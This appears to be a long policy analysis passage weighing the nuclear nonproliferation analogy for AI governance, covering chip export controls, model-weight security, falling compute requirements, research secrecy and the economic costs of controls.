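Chips look most like fissile material in how few companies produce them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips. An AI Frontiers article that opposes the nuclear model notes that TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three producers, with the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By that measure, chips should be easier to control than equipment that nuclear exporters have been licensing for decades.

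Horowitz and Kahn reply in their AI Frontiers article that this concentration is temporary. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to catch up, and expertise slightly behind the leading edge is already spreading quickly. Nuclear history partly supports their argument. During the war, General Groves tried to secure the world's best uranium ore for the United States and Britain, but the Soviet Union turned to poorer ore at home and in Eastern Europe. ASML's machines are probably harder to replace than ore, since the company spent decades developing them.

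Frontier training is also hard to hide. Belfield projected in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The data centre would hold tens of millions of chips and draw five gigawatts, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people. A foreign government could watch a site that large being built.

The chips are much harder to find than the buildings, partly because they give off no radiation. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Sastry and colleagues accept this limit to the comparison. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, blames such leaks mainly on enforcers' inability to track large numbers of chips.

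Even a complete count of AI chips would not show what they were used for. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of weapons-grade uranium in dust wiped from surfaces in an enrichment plant, but a chip used to train a prohibited model looks the same as one used to recommend films.

A chip is like a centrifuge, and unlike the plutonium in a bomb, in that it can be reused. It can finish one training run and start another, and a customer on another continent can rent it. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use chips as well as where they keep them. Baker (2023), one of the studies Hatz reviews, argues that such monitoring could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early.

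The two sides disagree most about excludability, meaning how far a government can keep others from getting something. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get without them. The evidence on chips is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. But the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and the use of synthetic data.

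Some of the gaps in the chip controls came from the rules themselves. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed two loopholes. Officials had just hurriedly tried to close one, involving overseas subsidiaries, but the other, involving chip foundries, was still open. In January, the administration had reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Licensing sales to a main rival doesn't show that chips are impossible to withhold, because the government may simply want the sales.

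Comparing chips to fissile material assumes that the best AI will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and describes it as a particular set of scientific hypotheses and technological trajectories. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever fears the compute-heavy approach may not bring rapid breakthroughs. If so, chips would constrain the most advanced models less.

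### Civilian users and private owners

Uranium for civilian use differs physically from uranium for military use, though the line between them is blurred. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 per cent. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes how IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons keep to civilian use, but argues that the model would suit AI badly.

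A power company has little use for weapons-grade uranium, so the level of enrichment helps distinguish civilian from military purposes. Lawmakers hope that compute thresholds can do something similar for AI, but a threshold measures only the size of a training run, and AI companies make larger runs to sell better products to ordinary customers.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology did not always hold, as India's 1974 explosion showed. Hatz describes a proposal by Hickey (2024) to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. The proposal draws on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. This might work for software that guides a weapon, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general model that writes both accounting software and cyberattacks.

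Another difference is that companies rather than governments lead in AI. This matters less if only a few companies can afford frontier training, and Belfield thinks international governance could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also let the US government regulate reactors it didn't own.

Commercial incentives are a bigger problem. An AI company earns more when more people use its models, so regulators would be asking it to hold back the product it sells. Nuclear regulators could usually expect plant owners to want plutonium kept on site, because utilities don't make money by distributing it.

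### Copying the weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the expensive part. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Nuclear accounting relies on checking stocks for missing material, but such a check would not reveal copied weights because the developer still has the original. The developer has to detect the theft as it happens, for instance by watching for large transfers out of its network.

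In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) sees the speed of diffusion as the key difference between nuclear technology and AI. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights. On this view, treaties like those that worked for arms control may be too slow for AI.

Supporters of the uranium comparison can answer that weights are useless without chips. *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) says that frontier models usually need data-centre hardware, so a thief would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to use one. This probably overstates the barrier, because running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, and people can rent that many by the hour.

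Chips limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run at once. That limit matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents working together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face, but much less if one copy answering one person's questions is enough to help with a weapon.

According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls. AI Frontiers adds that states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if the open-weight models close behind the best closed ones are good enough for most military and criminal purposes.

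### The falling need for compute

Developers keep reaching the same capability with less compute by improving model designs, data and the use of hardware. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls *r*-fold every year, it will take *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations, the usual regulatory threshold.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
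|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

According to Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. After three years at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that originally needed five times that much compute would need less than GPT-4 did.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Sixtyfold is hard to believe as a lasting trend, because after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about a quarter of the compute used for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that took about 2 × 10²¹ operations.

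Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its own estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. As a check, it looked for later models that matched an earlier model's estimated capability with less compute. It also found that, for a given compute budget, capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale. Both comparisons depend on knowing how much compute each model took, which leading companies often don't disclose.

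Algorithmic progress may not have a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gains depend heavily on the size of the training run and the older method used for comparison. By its extrapolation, two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

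Both changes help more in larger training runs. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over the period, so some of what looked like steady progress from new ideas may have come from using more compute. If so, a small group with a modest cluster will have gained less from better methods than the headline rates suggest, and the table would exaggerate its prospects.

According to *The Closing Window*, regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to catch the same dangerous capability, which would bring more developers under the rules. Eventually, small clusters that nobody monitors could train the dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, the paper says, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

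One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform very roughly 10²² operations in a year of continuous training. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²² after about eight years, or after about five years if the yearly fall were sixfold. A thousand H100s, a small cluster by the industry's standards, can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, and the requirement would fall to that level in about two years even at the slower rate.

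The amount of plutonium in a bomb has followed no such trend. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. In the 1990s, about half a century later, the Energy Department disclosed that four kilograms, a third less, could be enough for a weapon.

The cost of getting the bomb was less stable. Asterisk quotes a 1960s forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell "by a factor of two to five times". The prospect helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union together to limit the spread of the bomb. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a similar factor in a single year.

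Chips remain important even as training methods become more efficient, because the leading companies use the efficiency gains to build better models rather than to save money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would mean roughly 3,000 times as much by 2030 if the trend continued. A country with few chips would struggle to match the best current model, but it might well match the best model from three years earlier.

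Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing the spread of a particular capability. Nuclear export controls could serve the second purpose for decades, because a bomb built to a 1945 design can still destroy a city. Some AI capabilities lose their value sooner. By 2029, many software owners may have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model can find, though instructions for making a pathogen would still work.

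### A review of the analogy

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed what scholars had learned from comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She selected 43 studies that focused on AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history or institutions, and made recommendations.

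She sorted them into four areas:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** Several studies examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.
- **International security and strategy.** Researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence, but tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong name for the whole competition in AI, because most of its uses aren't military.
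- **International institutions and agreements.** Many studies consider an IAEA for AI. Most stress that software is hard to monitor and that governments disagree about the risks, and many would combine features of several existing bodies.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer group of studies looks at how regulators license nuclear plants, investigate accidents and assign liability. Hatz calls it quite optimistic, since it suggests that governments can adapt methods that already work.

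Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ so much. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also helps them recognize policies that would fail, and the differences between the technologies are as informative for this as the similarities.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it isn't evidence that governments can transfer nuclear controls to AI. Her selection of studies probably also favours the analogy. She left out work that made no recommendations or didn't engage closely with a nuclear case, and someone who thought the comparison was worthless would have had little reason to write a study that met those criteria. More tellingly, she reports that researchers working on verification often turned to chips when they found software too hard to inspect, so even people sympathetic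 to the analogy apply it mainly to hardware.

### Controlling things without a physical form

Weights, methods and API access have no physical form. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. One possible reason, according to R Street, a free-market think tank, is that officials can inspect physical exports. They check an item's serial number, assess the security of the place that stores it, and visit to make sure it is still there. When customers use a model over the internet, officials have no such place to visit.

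Encryption is the obvious precedent. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency had the field largely to itself, and the government classified the most advanced techniques, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That was close to the nuclear monopoly of 1946, but it did not depend on a scarce material. Once people outside government had the ideas, they could write the programs themselves. Solicitors Journal notes that internet connections now routinely use algorithms that Americans could not legally have exported in the 1990s.

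People also found ways around the encryption rules, which restricted software but not printed matter. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

A frontier model would be harder to export in print. At a thousand numbers to the page, a trillion weights would fill a billion pages. But they would also fit on one large hard drive, so the model's size would not prevent theft. Sherman's point applies most clearly to training methods, which people can write down and explain, as they could with encryption. It applies less well to closed weights and API access, because a company can guard the weights and control who uses its servers.

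### Chips, weights, methods and services

Chips are close enough to fissile material for a licensing system to work at the frontier, perhaps for some years. Governments would have to track individual chips and stop making exceptions for sales they want. They would also have to act together, because a Chinese buyer needs only one willing supplier. The American Action Forum points out that American controls have historically been stricter than those of US allies. Governments should also expect any particular capability to fall below the licensing threshold eventually.

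Closed weights are more like a secret than a material. A government can require companies to guard them and can license transfers abroad, but it can't keep an inventory of them as it does of plutonium. Almost all the effort has to go into preventing the first theft or release, because inspectors can't recover every copy afterwards.

Training methods are closer to the knowledge that Congress protected as Restricted Data than to any nuclear material. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that controls on general-purpose AI software and untrained algorithms would harm American research, because developers rely so heavily on sharing work online. But leaked training methods can weaken controls on chips, because they can directly reduce the number of chips needed. A leaked bomb drawing, by contrast, did little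 to reduce the amount of plutonium that a country needed.

API access is the least like uranium. R Street notes that a customer signs up with an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and can pass the answers to anyone. Just Security adds that a user in a restricted country might get code for a missile guidance system from an American model without having the weights. Unlike a uranium exporter, however, the provider can cut off every customer at once, as Anthropic did on 12 June. It can also refuse particular requests and keep a record of the rest.

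R Street says the customer checks required of banks do not legally apply to AI companies. Congress could write similar rules for frontier models, but they would probably stop ordinary criminals more often than foreign intelligence services, which can recruit someone with a genuine American passport.

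## Whether secrecy slows rivals more than the country that imposes it

Training methods have no physical form, so only secrecy can keep them from a rival. But a law that hides a method from Chinese researchers also hides it from most American ones, so classification extends a lead only if it delays the rival more than it delays researchers at home.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear secrecy first failed at Los Alamos, where it was strictest. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. That summer the CIA had estimated that the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953.

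The spies probably saved the Soviets less time than the CIA's surprise suggests. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. In 1951 they also tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. If Holloway is right, keeping out every spy would have delayed the first Soviet bomb by two or three years.

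Most of the Soviet delay had little to do with secrets. Soviet physicists had the American design in 1945 but still needed four years to build a bomb, largely because they had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel. Soviet search teams found about a hundred tons of uranium in occupied Germany that year, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly thought this saved a year. The find may therefore have saved a third to a half as much time as the spies did.

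Centrifuge designs spread through people who had worked on the machines. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, helped develop the centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt it from memory at the University of Virginia. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan. About three years later, Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium.

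Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but had no working plant when it gave up the programme in 2003. It had the secrets and much of the hardware, but lacked the engineers to use them.

In 1964 the American government set out to test how effective its secrecy about bomb design was. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, hired two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and told them to design a bomb from public sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

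The physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They still needed security clearances, because anything they designed would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

They chose a plutonium bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They admitted that a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have taken much less time. They had a rough design by the end of 1965, and a year later they had a final one detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it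 would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy about a basic bomb design added at most about three years of part-time work for two or three people. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew a bomb was possible, which no secrecy law could have hidden after August 1945, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

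The experiment is weaker evidence about building a bomb than about designing one. Livermore estimated that most of the cost would be in the plutonium. Making 50 kilograms would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. The designers saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, so secrecy may have protected advanced weapons for longer.

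The Energy Department still withholds the list of public sources they used. This makes some sense, because a newcomer could learn from the list which of thousands of papers matter. Secrecy may therefore still slow a rival after the underlying facts are public, though perhaps not by much.

### Research at home

The best evidence on whether secrecy slows the country that imposes it comes from patents. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. The office issued about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received one couldn't get a patent and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, leaving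 fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear inventions.

Gross used the programme's sudden end to compare inventions that had been kept secret for different lengths of time. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for a few months. Comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy. He compared each group with other patents of the same year and type, and left out the Manhattan Project. If secrecy hinders later research, fewer later inventions should have built on the ones that were secret for longest.

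They did, for firms that weren't doing research for the government's wartime science agency. Other things equal, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent than one filed in 1940. The difference comes mainly from patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then fades. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on work, with inventors eventually returning to the ideas years late.

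Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents, though Gross thinks a switch to trade secrets would have been more common among large firms.

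Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. In the 1944 and 1946 editions, about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared but almost none of those from secret patents did, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

Secrecy kept the inventions out of print. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and millions of scanned books, and found that their use jumped only from 1945. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn about the inventions before then, but it doesn't show that secrecy hid them from Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, or slowed those countries down. The study therefore measures the harms of secrecy much better than its benefits.

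According to Gross's summary of a few related studies, better access to patent documents and earlier publication led to more local patenting, more citations and more licensing. Some legal scholars are sceptical, since lawyers draft patents to reveal as little as possible and much of the content is available elsewhere. Wartime secrecy orders did more than withhold patent documents, because they stopped inventors from disclosing the idea in any form.

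Gross's most useful result for AI may be that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by the government's research contractors. These contractors could ask for permission to disclose their inventions, especially to military suppliers. An AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes might therefore lose less than the average suggests, if its rules let the cleared laboratories exchange results. Universities and start-ups outside the project would be in the position of the small firms without contracts. The country's total loss would depend on how many of its new ideas come from these outsiders.

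### How far rivals trail in AI

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability. The previous estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and found the opposite trend. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

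GLM-5.2 did less well in longer exercises. One is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show what either model could do against a well-protected company.

Neither group measured Chinese AI as such. Both open models in AISI's report are Chinese, as is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger open models on Epoch's index. But the figures compare release dates, which are not a direct measure of what each country can do. A Chinese laboratory could keep a better model private, and a company anywhere may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

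The estimates are also less precise than "four months" suggests. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the central score of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after Kimi. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Both estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap at the end of the year could be larger.

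Even if the four-month estimate is right, it doesn't show how Chinese developers keep up, and secrecy would affect only some of the ways they might be doing it.

According to Aschenbrenner, the leading American companies had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, yet their lead over rivals has stayed at a few months. This weakens what would be the strongest argument for classification, that rivals keep up by reading American research. The lead might be even smaller if the companies still published, but withholding their research clearly hasn't given them a lead of years.

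Chinese laboratories could be making the same discoveries themselves. They employ many capable researchers, who can learn from a successful American product which direction is worth trying, much as the Livermore physicists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Classifying the method doesn't help much unless the government also hides the product.

A third route is distillation from American models. AI Frontiers notes OpenAI's suggestion that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model to build R1. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later with a paper describing its own method. If OpenAI is right, selling access to o1 revealed much of what the company had not published. If DeepSeek worked out the method alone, secrecy delayed it by four months. Either explanation weakens the case for classifying methods while leaving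 the models on sale.

Theft is the fourth possibility. It is the one better security would do most to prevent and the hardest to measure, because a successful thief has no reason to disclose it.

### Keeping secrets from states

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI checked their backgrounds, and staff at Los Alamos lived on site and could talk about their work only with their closest colleagues. Fuchs and Hall still leaked the design. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, took many secret files from the National Security Agency. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders could be threats. The agency then required two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored staff for unusual behaviour.

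A government project would therefore probably leak less than a company, but it would still leak. Imperfect secrecy may be enough for some purposes. Model weights can take up terabytes, so a laboratory that limits how fast data leaves the building has a fair chance of noticing a theft. AI Frontiers reports that Sella Nevo thinks a project needs the highest of RAND's five security levels only if it is so important that it must withstand a state's top-priority operations.

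Weights become harder to protect once customers can use the model. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions through its API. Nevo contrasts this with encryption, where decades of trial and error have shown that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it; nobody has comparable evidence for AI models.

A criminal case shows how exposed conversations at an AI company can be, though it is weak evidence about foreign spies. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*, the complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. OpenAI staff found it around 30 September, about two days after its suspected installation. He has pleaded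 not guilty.

Officials at first implied that the case involved more than eavesdropping. Prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case when he warned that commercial and state espionage are both "realities", but Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call the case state-sponsored.

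By late November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy or a foreign agent, or that he had stolen trade secrets. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors also said one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

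Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the man had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was targeting executives' conversations. Recordings of those conversations could reveal a training method, or at least which methods had failed, without anyone accessing the company's servers.

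Rules like those for classified work would have made this scheme much harder, since they ban personal electronics and normally exclude foreign citizens. But losing foreign researchers would also slow research at home. Official clearance also did not prevent Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, from passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Weighing the delays

Suppose secrecy delays the rival by *R* months and research at home by *H* months. The lead then changes by *R* − *H*. If each month of lead is worth *v*, secrecy is worth

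*v* × (*R* − *H*)

before counting other costs, such as lost sales.

In a hypothetical case, country A leads country B by four months and classifies its training methods. A's researchers can no longer discuss their work freely and progress 10 per cent more slowly, so after two years they have done 21.6 months' worth of research instead of 24, which makes *H* 2.4 months. The result depends on how B had been keeping up.

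| How B had been keeping up | Delay to B (*R*) | Delay to A (*H*) | A's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by reading and stealing A's methods | 6 months | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| Partly that way, partly by its own research | 3 months | 2.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Mostly by its own research and by distilling A's models | 1 month | 2.4 months | 2.6 months |

In the last case A has reduced its own lead, even though its secrecy kept every classified paper from B. The gain in the first case would disappear if secrecy slowed A's research by 25 per cent instead of 10, because *H* would then be six months.

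When *R* is smaller than *H*, secrecy shortens the lead, however valuable that lead is. Advocates of classification often argue that a few months could decide a war, which implies that *v* is very large. If they are right, shortening the lead would be a disaster, so it is more important to estimate *R* and *H* correctly. But a large *v* is not evidence that *R* is larger than *H*.

Nobody has measured either number for AI, but the evidence suggests that secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile for closed weights. Few employees need direct access to them, so *H* should be small, and a thief who gets them avoids the whole cost of training. Companies can guard weights without classifying any research.

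Classifying a particular training method is more doubtful. It might work for a surprising result that few people know about and no product reveals, as it did for Fermi's graphite measurement in 1940. It would work less well for a method behind a model that millions of people use. Classifying a whole field of AI research seems likely to shorten the lead, because it would cut off everyone outside the cleared laboratories from that research while Chinese researchers continued to publish and read each other's work.

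Advocates could reply that a government project wouldn't sell its models, so a rival would have nothing to distil and less to imitate. That would raise *R*, perhaps by a lot. But it would also keep the models from hospitals and power companies that could use them to fix their software. In the case of hacking, much of the lead's value comes from those repairs.

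## What controls would cost the AI industry and the economy

Lost sales barely mattered to Congress in 1946, because there was hardly any private nuclear business to disrupt. The government had paid for the plants, hired companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide to run some of them, and was the only buyer of what they made. Congress promised to compensate private owners of fissionable material, which cost little because there were so few of them. The licensing that Congress introduced in 1954 opened a market to companies, whereas a licensing law for frontier AI would restrict companies that already have customers.

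### The size of the industry

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic disclosed a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and $81 billion a month later.

OpenAI's figure is less certain. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while press reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. Either the company grew extraordinarily fast in six weeks or the reports measured different things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures also may not be comparable. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from an investment newsletter, cites analysis suggesting that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud partners in full, while its peers count only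 their own share.

Investment is much larger than revenue. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for frontier models, because the same data centres also run email and online shops.

Estimates of how much AI contributes to American growth depend mainly on how they treat imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed roughly two-fifths of growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. But many of the chips and servers came from Asia, and spending on imports doesn't add to American GDP.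 Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded that the net contribution in 2025 was close to zero. AI investment probably added something to growth, but well under half of it. None of these estimates includes whatever companies gain from using AI.

The industry has also promised to spend money it hasn't yet earned. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after 30 September, almost exactly equal to its annual revenue run rate on that date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. It could therefore survive a bad fortnight, but a permanent loss of foreign customers would be harder to withstand.

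### How the losses would arise

Foreign sales are the most obvious loss. Training a model costs the same whether the company sells it in one country or a hundred, so foreign customers help pay for the next model. *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies' 1987 report on Cold War export controls, also warned that a company may not develop a new technology if it expects controls to spoil the market for it.

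A control on foreigners can also take the product away from customers at home, as the June letter did. Many customers had built Fable 5 or Mythos 5 into their own software that sends requests automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised these customers to check their internal tools, sales systems and automated agents for calls to either model, including those made through an alias or a fallback setting. They also had to find out whether foreign staff could use those systems.

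The June letter kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from its newest models for two weeks. AI companies are short of skilled people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That average overstates what the company would lose if any one engineer left. Still, a long restriction would probably push foreign researchers towards laboratories in other countries, and they would take their knowledge with them.

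Investors also have to allow for the possibility of another letter. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks, so prices are better evidence of how investors see the risk. Traders could already bet on Anthropic's future share price through a cryptocurrency exchange. Oninvest reports that the price fell about 4 per cent in the first minutes after the news and rose above its previous level within days.

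The forecaster FutureSearch found that the ban mostly made the bad outcomes worse. After Lutnick lifted the controls, its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value in 90 days rose from about $627 billion to around $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Both pieces of evidence are weak, since one comes from a small speculative market and the other from one forecaster's model. But Anthropic later sought a valuation of about $1 trillion in its share sale, so the episode can't have frightened investors much.

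Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, as Andreessen Horowitz argues. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the letter to argue its case. A ten-person start-up would have had trouble doing that while running its business. Customers can also suffer if officials choose who gets a model first, because a bank or software company on the approved list gets a head start over its competitors. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but didn't like the government picking OpenAI's customers.

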